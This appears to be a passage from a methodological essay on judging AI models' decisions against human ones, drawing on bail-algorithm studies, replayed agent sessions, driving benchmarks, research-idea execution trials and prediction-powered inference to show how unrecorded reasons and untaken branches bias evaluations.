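The evaluator has the algorithm rank the lenient judge's 90 released defendants by risk, then counts the 20 riskiest as held. That leaves 70 released, the same number as the strict judge. If 11 of those 20 failed to return, 9 failures remain among the 70, compared with the strict judge's 14, so the algorithm has done better. The evaluator hasn't had to guess how anyone would have behaved, because the lenient judge released all 70.

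The comparison is fair only if the two judges see similar defendants. Assigning cases to judges at random is meant to ensure this, even for things nobody records, such as whether the defendant's family came to court. The method also needs a lenient judge with many cases, and it cannot evaluate an algorithm that would release more people than the most lenient judge does.

The algorithm benefits from the lenient judge's decisions to hold 10 people, perhaps for good reasons that were visible only in court. Suppose that, working alone, it would have released 5 of those 10 and instead held 5 others, 2 of whom failed to return. Its total would be the 7 remaining failures plus up to 5 more, depending on how many of the 5 it released would have failed to return. Here the algorithm beats the strict judge even at 12 failures. With a less lenient judge, more outcomes would be unknown and the conclusion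 might not hold.

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) applied these ideas to bail in New York City. In one simulation, an algorithm's choices reduced crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9% without more crime. Contraction alone could not produce those figures, because the simulated policy releases some people whom judges had held, and Kleinberg and colleagues had to estimate how those people would have behaved. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) calls contraction a heuristic and summarizes the finding more cautiously, saying that algorithms can outperform some judges.

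Kleinberg and colleagues also consider that judges may want something the algorithm isn't predicting. A judge who cares mainly about violent crime, or about racial inequality, could look like a poor predictor of crime in general. They report that the algorithm's gains extended to violent crime and could come with smaller racial disparities, which makes this explanation less likely. The concern remains for other work, where people's aims are more varied and harder to list.

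Ashesh Rambachan later studied New York City's judges with a method that allows for private information. According to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*, Rambachan estimates that at least 20% of them make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct from defendants' characteristics. This is a minimum because private information could explain the decisions of other judges who may also be making mistakes. So private information doesn't justify every decision that looks wrong from the record, but the evidence against a particular judge has to be strong enough to rule it out as an explanation.

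### Showing a judge the advice at random

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, used a randomized trial to deal with unrecorded reasons. A judge in Dane County, Wisconsin, chose between cash bail, which requires a deposit, and a signature bond, which does not. A risk score called the Public Safety Assessment uses a defendant's age and nine facts about their criminal history to predict missed hearings, new crimes and new violent crimes. A fixed formula turns these predictions into a recommendation. The researchers randomized whether the judge saw the recommendation, and the judge made the decision in every case.

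The first comparison is between the same judge with and without the advice. Nobody knows how many people in either group received cash bail unnecessarily, but the difference between the two numbers can still be calculated.

| | Released, then arrested again | Released, not arrested again |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 150 | 550 |
| Judge with advice | 140 | 540 |

The advice prevented 10 releases that ended in a new arrest. Because the groups were formed at random, both should contain about the same number of people who would not be arrested again if released. The judge with advice released 10 fewer of them, so must have imposed 10 more unnecessary cash bails, which leaves the total number of mistakes unchanged. The judge's unrecorded reasons don't bias this comparison because they are equally common in both groups.

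Nobody let the score decide alone, so its performance can only be bounded. Its recommendation is available for every case, and the unknown results belong to defendants on whom the judge imposed cash bail but whom the score would have released. D’Amour shows that with one group of cases and no other information, the width of the range is

(1 + ℓ) × the share of such defendants,

where ℓ is the cost of an unnecessary cash bail relative to a release that ends in a new arrest. In the earlier example, with ℓ = 1, this is 2 × 15% = 30 percentage points, the distance from 18 fewer mistakes to 12 more.

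Having two groups narrows the range further. Suppose that, among defendants the score would release, the judge alone releases 50% who stay out of trouble and 10% who don't, while the judge with advice releases 48% who do and 14% who don't. Since the groups are alike, at least 50% of these defendants would stay out of trouble and at least 14% would not. That leaves 36% unknown, compared with 40% using only the first group and 38% using only the second. D'Amour notes that this improves on an earlier approach by Lakkaraju and colleagues, which compared the algorithm only with the most lenient decision-maker.

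### What the bail trial found

The published analysis covers 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the trial's cases. Of these arrests, 25% involved a new crime. The judge went against the score's recommendation slightly more than 30% of the time. Seeing the recommendation increased the judge's agreement with it by 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0) but had no significant effect on the rate of mistakes.

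The score alone would have imposed substantially more unnecessary cash bails than the judge did. The difference in releases followed by a new crime was generally not statistically significant. Ben-Michael and colleagues conclude that the score performs worse than the judge, but this depends on ℓ, the relative weight of the two errors. The judge is clearly better only if an unnecessary cash bail counts at least 1.78 times as much as a release followed by a new crime. Below that, we can't tell from the data which is better. The score was not clearly better at any value of ℓ they tried, from 0.01 to 100.

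They also tried replacing the judge with Llama 3, an openly available language model, and gave it the same facts about each defendant that the score uses. It too was harsher than the judge and would have imposed substantially more unnecessary cash bails, both overall and in every group of defendants they examined. This required no new hearings, because a model's choice can be computed for any past case. Llama 3 is far behind current models, so its result is weak evidence of how well one of them would do. A newer model might use the file better, but it would still have no information about what happened in the courtroom.

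Greiner, in Harvard Gazette's *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), suggested that the algorithm had been set too harshly, and the researchers argued that recalibrating it could fix this. That seems plausible but would be hard to confirm from the same records, because a more lenient score would recommend releasing more people the judge had not released, and their outcomes on release are unknown. The researchers could detect the original score's harshness because the judge had released many of the people it would have treated more strictly.

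The result is consistent with Kleinberg's findings. The New York simulation held either the jailing rate or the crime rate fixed, so the algorithm could not do worse than the judges just by being too harsh. The Wisconsin trial tested a particular score, with its threshold already set, against one judge who may have been unusually good. Both results could be true of the same algorithm if it ranked defendants well but its threshold was set in the wrong place.

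The trial has other limits. Ben-Michael and colleagues define a correct decision by what the defendant would do after release on a signature bond, and ignore how cash bail itself might change what happens. Cash bail isn't the same as jail, since some defendants pay it and go home. The method also assumes that the judge's decision in one case didn't depend on whether the score was shown in earlier ones. A judge who learned how the score usually rated defendants might start to rate them the same way without seeing it, which would make the advice appear less influential than it was.

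Ben-Michael and colleagues also looked for cases where the advice would help. The best rule they found shows the score only for defendants with high risk ratings for both missed hearings and new crimes, plus a warning for violence. It would lower the mistake rate by about one percentage point, so even well-targeted advice would have changed little here.

### When the page leaves out the reason

Records of engineering and research work leave more outcomes unknown than bail records do. A defendant in jail cannot miss a hearing by running away, so one of the judge's two options has a known result. An engineer's alternatives all have uncertain results, so whenever the model disagrees with the engineer, the result of the model's choice is unknown.

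Suppose the model and the engineer choose the same step at 60 of 100 decision points, and 45 of those steps work. At the other 40, the engineer's step works 20 times. The engineer's success rate is 65%, while the model's could be from 45% to 85%. Suppose also that steps like the 40 the model chose there worked 60% of the time when other engineers took them. If they would work equally often here, 24 of the 40 would work, and the model's success rate would be 69%, higher than the engineer's.

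But the engineer may have had an unrecorded reason for not taking those steps. The model's lead disappears if the steps would have worked only half the time, which lowers the odds of success by a third, from 1.5 to 1. Something the engineer learned in one conversation with a colleague could easily make that much difference.

Missing reasons can skew the grade for or against the model, depending on what the grader sees. Suppose the engineer needed the run working before a ten o'clock meeting, and raising the limit took two minutes while checking the configuration would have taken an hour. A grader who sees only the logs will probably call the engineer's step careless and give the model an undeserved win. If the grader goes by results instead, missing information can count against the model. When a colleague has told the engineer exactly which file is broken, the engineer's step looks brilliant,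 but a model that saw only the logs could have matched it only by luck.

Both errors could occur in Anthropic's test. Some of the 129 detours may have been sensible responses to a deadline or a request that never appeared in the session. Some of the 127 strong moves may have been strong because the researcher knew something the models did not, in which case the models' 20% win rate on them partly reflects missing information. The records include whatever the researchers typed to Claude, which probably covers many of their reasons. They wouldn't include a conversation in the corridor or a result the researcher remembered from another project.

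An evaluator can separate knowledge from judgment by also testing engineers who weren't involved and who see the same page as the model. Suppose a panel that knows the whole background rates the original engineers' steps at 7.0 out of 9 on average, the model's at 6.0 and the outside engineers' at 5.5. The model then chooses slightly better than people with the same information, but worse than the people who were there. The comparison with the outside engineers is about the model's judgment, but the comparison with the original engineers matters more to a team that is thinking of letting the model decide, unless the team can also give it the missing information.

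Some of that information is easy to collect. At each decision point, the engineer could write one sentence explaining the step before knowing how it turns out. A reason written afterwards is less reliable, because someone who has just lost a day to a bad idea will be tempted to justify it. The evaluator should show the sentence to the grader, and should show the model any facts in it that the engineer had already learned from other people. If the sentence also reveals which step the engineer chose, someone must extract those facts first. The evaluator could also let the model ask questions before answering, since asking the colleague about the configuration change might well have been the best next step.

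Differences in how readily people approve things can also help when, as in bail, cases reach decision-makers by chance. Suppose two managers decide which proposed experiments get computing time, proposals are assigned to them by chance, and one approves 90% while the other approves 60%. An evaluator could have the model remove experiments from the generous manager's approved list until 60% of that manager's proposals remain, then count how many of those succeeded. The strict manager's unrecorded reasons would not affect the count, because every experiment on the list was run. However, proposals seldom reach managers by chance. People usually take an idea to whoever is likely to approve it, so the generous manager may see weaker proposals.

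A team that wants to know whether to adopt the model as an adviser could copy the Wisconsin design and show the model's suggestion at a randomly chosen half of decision points. The engineers keep their private knowledge and can reject a suggestion that ignores it. If they solve 65% of problems by evening without the suggestions and 70% with them, the five-point difference estimates how much the advice helps people who have information that isn't in the record. It doesn't show how well the model would do without the engineers, since they may have rejected its worst suggestions because of information it didn't have.

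## When can the other branch be run, and how far do a few runs go?

An evaluator who can restore the work to its state at the decision point can try the model's step instead of guessing where it would have led. For the crashing run, this means restoring the files, the settings and the last saved copy of the half-trained model, then checking the configuration and letting someone continue until evening. The engineer's unrecorded reasons can no longer bias the comparison, because the evaluator chooses which step to take.

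Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, built a test of this kind around AI agents that do office work for an imaginary online shop, such as refunding customers for late deliveries. After an agent fails a task, another model reads the whole session, picks a step and proposes one action to replace it. A program restores the shop to its state before that step by repeating every earlier action and confirming that each response matches the recorded one exactly. It then takes the proposed action, and the same agent finishes the task alone. The program does this five times, then five times more with the agent's original action. The proposal's score is

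success rate after the proposed action − success rate after the original action.

The test needs no grader, because a program checks the final state of the shop, down to the cent on each refund.

### Why the recorded step needs new runs too

Repeating a recorded step is useful even when its result is known, because that result is only one of those the step could have had. Canale and Soulis kept only tasks that an agent failed at least twice in three fresh attempts. Even so, when they replayed the agent's own action at a randomly chosen step, the agent went on to succeed 27.7% of the time. Without these replays for comparison, a model that changed nothing would have appeared to repair more than a quarter of the failures.

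Suppose that raising the memory limit and checking the configuration would each rescue the crashing run 40% of the time, and that the engineer's one attempt failed. An evaluator who runs only the model's branch five times will see about two successes and may conclude that the model's step is 40 points better. The same bias toward the model would occur throughout Anthropic's 129 detours, which the evaluators chose because the recorded step went badly. If the engineer's attempt had succeeded, the error would favor the engineer by 60 points. Running both branches repeatedly would show that each step works about 40% of the time.

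A few runs reveal little about a single decision. When success rates are near 50%, the difference between two branches with *k* runs each has a standard error of √(0.5 / *k*). With five runs each, the standard error is 32 percentage points, and the 95% interval extends about 62 points either way. In one ReplayRCA task, the agent succeeded in all five runs after a corrected email and in one of five after its original email. Two equally good steps would produce a split this uneven about 5% of the time. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) warns against treating such counts as the true success rate. Five successes out of five are compatible with any true rate above about 48%.

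Averages over many decisions are much steadier. If the true difference between the steps varies from one decision to the next with a standard deviation of *s*, the average over *n* decisions has a standard error of

√[(*s*² + 0.5 / *k*) / *n*].

If *s* is 30 points and the evaluator has 600 runs to use, five runs per branch at 60 decision points give an interval of about 11 points either way, while one run per branch at 300 decision points gives about 9. An evaluator who wants an average should therefore spread the runs over as many decisions as possible. Repeating a decision many times is necessary only for a verdict on that particular decision.

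Using the same random events in both branches also reduces the number of runs needed. *Look Back* (Kim, Abbasov and colleagues, 2026) trains AI agents this way, using a learned model of the environment to predict what another action would have led to under the same random events. This separates the effect of the action from chance. When the branches are training runs, the evaluator can use the same random seed in both, so that the data arrive in the same order. If the two results then have a correlation of 0.8, one matched pair estimates the difference as precisely as five unmatched pairs.

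### What an evaluator can put back

Board games are the easiest case, because a position and a few facts about earlier moves describe the whole state. A chess or Go program can explore moves that nobody played and estimate each one's chance of winning. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023) compared the estimated win rates of more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021 with those of an AI program's preferred moves. The comparison required 58 billion hypothetical positions. Human decisions improved markedly after superhuman programs appeared. No other field has measured untaken steps so completely, although the win rates are the program's estimates of how a game between very strong players would go.

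*Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026) describes a physics simulator that can copy its complete state into several branches, which then share a past and differ in one chosen change. Restoring a real training run involves more, including the code, the installed packages, the order of the data and any outside services the run calls. Rerunning the engineer's step also tests whether the restoration worked. If the original run crashed three times overnight but the restored run never crashes whatever anyone does, the evaluator has failed to restore something, perhaps a faulty machine that somebody has since replaced.

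The other limit is machine time. Five runs of each branch at all 129 of Anthropic's detours would take 1,290 continuations. If each took two hours, ten machines would need about 11 days to finish them, and every new model would need its own set of runs for the untaken branch. Many research steps lead to experiments that take far longer than two hours.

Driving is harder because other people respond to what the car does. The benchmark *NAVSIM* (2024) leaves those responses out. A driving model receives camera images from a real recorded moment and proposes a path for the next four seconds. A program then simulates the car following that path while the other road users move as they did in the recording. This makes the test easy to run and repeat, but it has the same flaw as Waymo's ratings, because the other road users are still reacting to what the real car did. *BLUE* (2026), which uses the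 benchmark, notes that it also misses longer interactions and errors that build on one another.

Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, addressed both problems in a second version. Other vehicles now follow a simple rule for adjusting to the car, although pedestrians still follow the recording. To test how a driving model recovers from its own deviations, Cao and colleagues prepare images of what the car's cameras would have seen from nearby positions four seconds later. The model plans again from each of those positions. If *x*ᵢ is one of the positions and *x̂* is where the model's first path ended, the second score counts in proportion to

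exp(−‖*x*ᵢ − *x̂*‖² / 2σ²),

so positions close to where the car would really have been matter most. The setting σ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. The final score is the first score multiplied by this weighted average.

Cao and colleagues compared results for 83 planning programs with their scores in a simulation where the program keeps steering and the traffic keeps responding. The two-stage score explained 80% of the variation in the simulation scores, compared with 70% for a single stage. The average distance between a program's path and the human driver's had almost no relation to the simulation scores, which is a reason to be wary of grading a next step by its similarity to what the person did. Because the comparison was with a simulation, the 80% doesn't measure how well the two-stage score predicts driving on real roads. *Do Better Visual Representations Always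 Lead to Better End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2026) also tests planners in HUGSIM, a simulator that redraws the scene and moves the surrounding vehicles in response to the car at every step.

Research sessions that involve other people have the same difficulty. If the model's branch begins by asking the colleague about the configuration change, the record contains no answer. The evaluator can have another model play the colleague, but must then decide how much the colleague would have remembered.

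A doctor who has given a patient one drug cannot return the patient to their earlier state and try the other, so the comparison has to begin before treatment. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a design called counterfactual randomization. The decision-maker first settles on an action, the evaluator records it, and the action to carry out is then chosen at random. As with the engineers' coin tosses, this is acceptable only when the doctor considers both options reasonable.

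Recording the intention preserves information that an ordinary trial loses. Suppose doctors intend surgery for half of their patients and drugs for the other half, and random assignment gives these recovery rates:

| What the doctor intended | Recovery after surgery | Recovery after drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Surgery | 80% | 60% |
| Drugs | 50% | 70% |

An ordinary trial would find that 65% of patients recover with either treatment, so a model that recommended surgery for everyone would also achieve 65%. The doctors' own choices achieve 75% because they noticed something about their patients that may not be in the trial's files. The design measures how much those unrecorded reasons raise the recovery rate, without anyone having to say what they are.

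### Who finishes the work

The engineer who fixed the crashing run now knows where the fault was and can't go back to not knowing. The evaluator must therefore find someone else to finish both branches, and the choice of person can determine which step comes out better.

In *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (2024), Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues showed this in chess. They paired Leela, a program far stronger than any person, with Maia, a program that imitates weak amateur players. Before every move, a coin toss decided which partner made it. They then replaced Leela with programs designed to leave positions that Maia could handle. Paired with Maia, one of these scored 66.5% against the team of Leela and Maia, counting draws as half. Playing alone against Leela in ordinary chess, it scored only about 14%. Leela's moves are better when Leela makes the next one, but a weaker partner may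 not find the follow-up that justifies them.

The same could be true of a crashing run. Suppose the evaluator runs all four combinations of step and continuation.

| Step | An engineer continues | The model continues |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the memory limit | 50% | 40% |
| Check the configuration | 40% | 60% |

The model's step does 10 points worse than the engineer's when an engineer continues the work. It does 20 points better when the model continues, perhaps because the model reads long configuration files more thoroughly. A team that wants advice for its engineers should use the middle column. A team that plans to hand over the whole job should compare the engineer's 50% with the model's 60%, but the difference between those two figures includes the effect of everything after the step, so it doesn't measure the model's judgment at the decision point.

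Having a model continue both branches is convenient because it can start each one with no memory of the other, but the model's own weaknesses then affect the result. *SCAN* (2025) makes this point about mathematical reasoning, where researchers often score a step by having a model complete the solution several times. The score measures whether that model can reach the answer from that step, not whether the step was correct. *GenPRM* (2025) observes that on hard problems the model may fail even after a correct step.

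A very strong continuation causes the opposite problem. If it would detect the bad setting within minutes after either step, both branches succeed and the runs show no difference between the steps. The runs are most informative when the continuation sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails.

The result of running a branch can depend heavily on which model carries it out, even among competent models. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026), language models proposed ways to improve the training of other models, and models then wrote the code and ran the experiments. On one of the two tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5's ideas produced a valid result 84% of the time when the same model carried them out, but only 42% of the time when GPT-5 did. An evaluator who used only GPT-5 would have counted many of Claude's ideas as failures for reasons that had little to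 do with the ideas.

The evaluator also has to decide whether whoever continues the run may read the reasons given for a step. A model's proposal might include "if the batch size has changed, set it back", which already contains the next two steps. Canale and Soulis deleted free-text explanations from the proposed actions so that the proposing model could not pass instructions to the agent. Deleting them isolates the value of the step itself. If the aim is to test the model as an adviser, the engineer should see the explanation, because a real user would.

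### What happens when someone carries out the ideas

Running the branches matters most if good judges often misjudge which step will work, and several experiments suggest that they do. ReplayRCA offers a small example. Canale and Soulis also scored each model by how often it chose the step that most other models blamed for the failure. GPT-6 Astra ranked first, agreeing on 87% of tasks, but it ranked eighth of 13 when the agents reran the tasks with its corrections. The reruns did not reliably separate any two models, so their order means little, but the correlation between the two rankings was only 0.43.

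The largest experiment tested whole research ideas. In 2024, Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto found that expert reviewers rated a language model's research ideas as more novel than those of human experts, but nobody had yet tried the ideas. For *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out ideas from both sources, randomly assigning each researcher one within their preferred topics. Experts wrote 19 of the ideas, and a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated the other 24. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on each project and wrote a short paper. They could adjust details of the experiments but not the central method. Then 58 reviewers scored the papers and code without knowing where the ideas had come from.

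| Average score, from 1 to 10 | Experts' ideas, before | Experts' ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas initially scored higher than the experts' ideas on every measure, but they scored lower on all of them by the end. The study's firmest result is that the AI ideas' scores fell significantly more. The final gap is less certain, because it is not statistically significant on any measure if each of the 43 projects counts once. It is significant on most measures only if each of the 181 reviews counts separately, and several reviews of one project are not independent evidence about where good ideas come from.

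The "after" scores are also opinions, since the reviewers were judging finished papers rather than a measured result. But these reviewers could see how the experiments turned out, while the earlier reviewers had to imagine it. A grader comparing two next steps is in the earlier reviewers' position, although "check the configuration" is much closer to its result than a research idea is to a paper. The model in the study is now very old. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a review of AI research agents, found no later results for this test, so nobody knows whether current models' ideas hold up better.

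Experts also struggle to predict results that researchers can measure directly. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, collected pairs of methods from published papers and asked which method in each pair had scored better on standard tests. On 45 pairs in language research, the majority vote of five specialists was right 48.9% of the time, though with so few pairs, their true accuracy could be as high as about 63%. Each specialist agreed with the majority 75% of the time, compared with the 69% expected if all five had tossed coins.

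Wen and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier comparisons, and it got 64.4% of the same pairs right. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) reports a similar benefit on a different set of pairs, where GPT-5 reached 61.1% and a much smaller model trained on past results reached 77.1%. An evaluator who has run some branches could likewise use the results to train a better grader for the rest.

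### Whole projects instead of single steps

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) have an agent carry out a whole research project, in what they call a shadow evaluation. They give the agent the central question of a good paper that is not yet public. The agent can't have learned the answer, because the findings aren't online. The original paper's authors then review the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

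Kirgis and colleagues did this with two papers, giving Claude Opus 4.8 six days and $3,000 of model use for each, plus computing power for experiments. The authors rejected both results, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without help, and the authors found the opening hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own first ideas. But the agents abandoned those hypotheses after tests too small to be conclusive, and responded to criticism by adding caveats instead of changing direction. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both left more than half of their model budget unspent. A second run of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same way.

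The agents might have scored well on a next-step test that sampled only the first few hours of these projects, since their early proposals resembled the experts'. The agents' worst choices were about when to give up on an idea and when to start again. To detect such failures, evaluators need decision points from late in a session, including points the model reached through its own earlier choices, which a record of human work doesn't contain.

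Shadow evaluations do not compare two branches from the same state. The reviewers had spent months on their own papers, while the agents had six days. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the work, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. The evaluation covered only two projects, and Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. They also published the reviews and most of the supporting material so that others could check their interpretation. The result is good evidence that these agents could not finish this kind of work, but it does not measure how good any single step was.

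### Correcting cheap grades with a few runs

Evaluators can usually afford to grade every case and run only some. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, show how to combine the two. The true average result equals the average grade plus the average error in the grades. All the cases together give a precise figure for the average grade, and a random sample of executed cases gives an estimate of the average error. Write *f* for a grade, *Y* for the result of running the case, *N* for the number of graded cases and *n* for the number of executed ones. The estimate is

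(average of *f* over all *N* cases) + (average of *Y* − *f* over the *n* executed cases).

Suppose graders prefer the model's step in 64% of 1,000 cases. The evaluator picks 100 at random and runs both branches. The graders had preferred the model in 66 of those, but its branch did better in only 54. The graders therefore overrated the model by 12 points, and the corrected win rate is 64 − 12 = 52%.

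This has the same form as the doubly robust estimator, but here the evaluator chose which cases to run and so knows exactly how likely each was to be chosen. Survey statisticians have long used the same formula under the name "difference estimator". It doesn't assume that the grades are any good. If they are useless, the correction is large and uncertain.

The uncertainty depends on how often the grades and the runs disagree. Suppose that in 18 of the 100 executed cases the graders preferred the model and the engineer's branch did better, and that in 6 the reverse happened. The errors then have a variance of 0.24 − 0.12² = 0.226, and the 95% interval is

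1.96 × √(0.226 / 100 + 0.230 / 1,000) = 0.098,

or about 10 points either way. The true win rate could be anywhere from 42% to 62%, so the apparently clear lead of 64% has disappeared.

The 100 runs alone would have given 54%, also with an interval of about 10 points, so grading the other 900 cases added no precision in this example. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a refinement that avoids this waste by multiplying every grade in the formula by a weight λ between 0 and 1. The estimate stays unbiased if the evaluator fixes λ in advance. With λ = 0, the estimate uses only the runs. The table shows the interval for three levels of disagreement, each with 66 wins in the grades and 54 in the runs.

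| Executed cases where grade and run disagree | Interval with full weight on the grades | Interval with the best weight | Interval from the runs alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 of 100 | ±7 points | ±7 points | ±10 points |
| 24 of 100 | ±10 points | ±8 points | ±10 points |
| 44 of 100 | ±13 points | ±10 points | ±10 points |

The best weight in the middle row is about one half. Even very good grades narrow the interval by only a third here, because 100 runs are too few to measure the remaining error well. The larger benefit is protection against bias. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) reports that when a model judge was strongly biased, the usual 90% intervals around its uncorrected win rates never contained the true figure, while corrected intervals contained it about as often as they should.

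The grades and the runs must measure the same thing. Suppose that at every decision point the model's step would succeed 55% of the time and the engineer's 45%. A perfect grader would prefer the model's step in every case. But if the evaluator runs each branch once and counts ties as half, the model's branch will win only 55% of the comparisons. The formula would then lower the graders' correct figure of 100% to 55%. It is safer to ask graders for each step's chance of success, then use the runs to correct the average difference between those forecasts.

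Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter*, do this for agents that answer questions by searching documents. A prediction model estimates how much each of the agent's decisions improved its chance of a correct, fully supported answer. For a random selection of decisions, a program restores the saved state and has the same agent finish once after the action it took and once after an alternative. The alternative comes from what the agent had seen up to that point, without reference to its actual choice. If *d* is the predicted value of a decision, *D* the difference between the two runs and *q* the probability of selecting that decision for a check, the corrected value is *d* for an unchecked decision and

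*d* + (*D* − *d*) / *q*

for a checked one. These values are right on average, with a variance of

σ² / *q* + (1/*q* − 1)(*d* − Δ)²,

where Δ is the decision's true value and σ² is the variance of *D*, the luck in the runs. Better predictions shrink only the second term. In a small artificial environment where Meng and colleagues could calculate every true value, the correction cut the typical error from 0.116 to 0.067 on a scale from −1 to 1.

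The formula allows an evaluator to check some decisions more often than others, for instance because they are quicker to run, but only if the evaluator picks decisions at random and records each one's probability of being picked. Running only the convenient cases can make the correction wrong. Suppose half of the 1,000 cases are quick to run, and the graders overrate the model by 2 points on the quick half and by 22 on the slow half. The average error is 12 points and the right figure is 52%. An evaluator who runs only quick cases will subtract 2 points instead of 12 and report 62%.

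The same bias can return after a fair draw if the evaluator drops failed runs. Some branches will crash, exceed the budget or never produce a result, and these are likely to have begun with an overambitious step. Dropping them leaves a sample of steps that were easy to carry out. The evaluator should decide beforehand what counts as failure, include every selected case, and rerun only those that stopped for a reason unrelated to the step, such as a power cut.

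The evaluator also has to be able to measure the result within a reasonable time. It is easy to check whether a training run lasts until evening without crashing. But a choice between two research directions may take a year to show results, and the evaluator may have to ask experts after a week how promising the work looks. The evaluator would then be correcting the graders' opinion of a step with another panel's opinion of what it led to. The second opinion would rest on more evidence, but nobody would yet know which direction was better.
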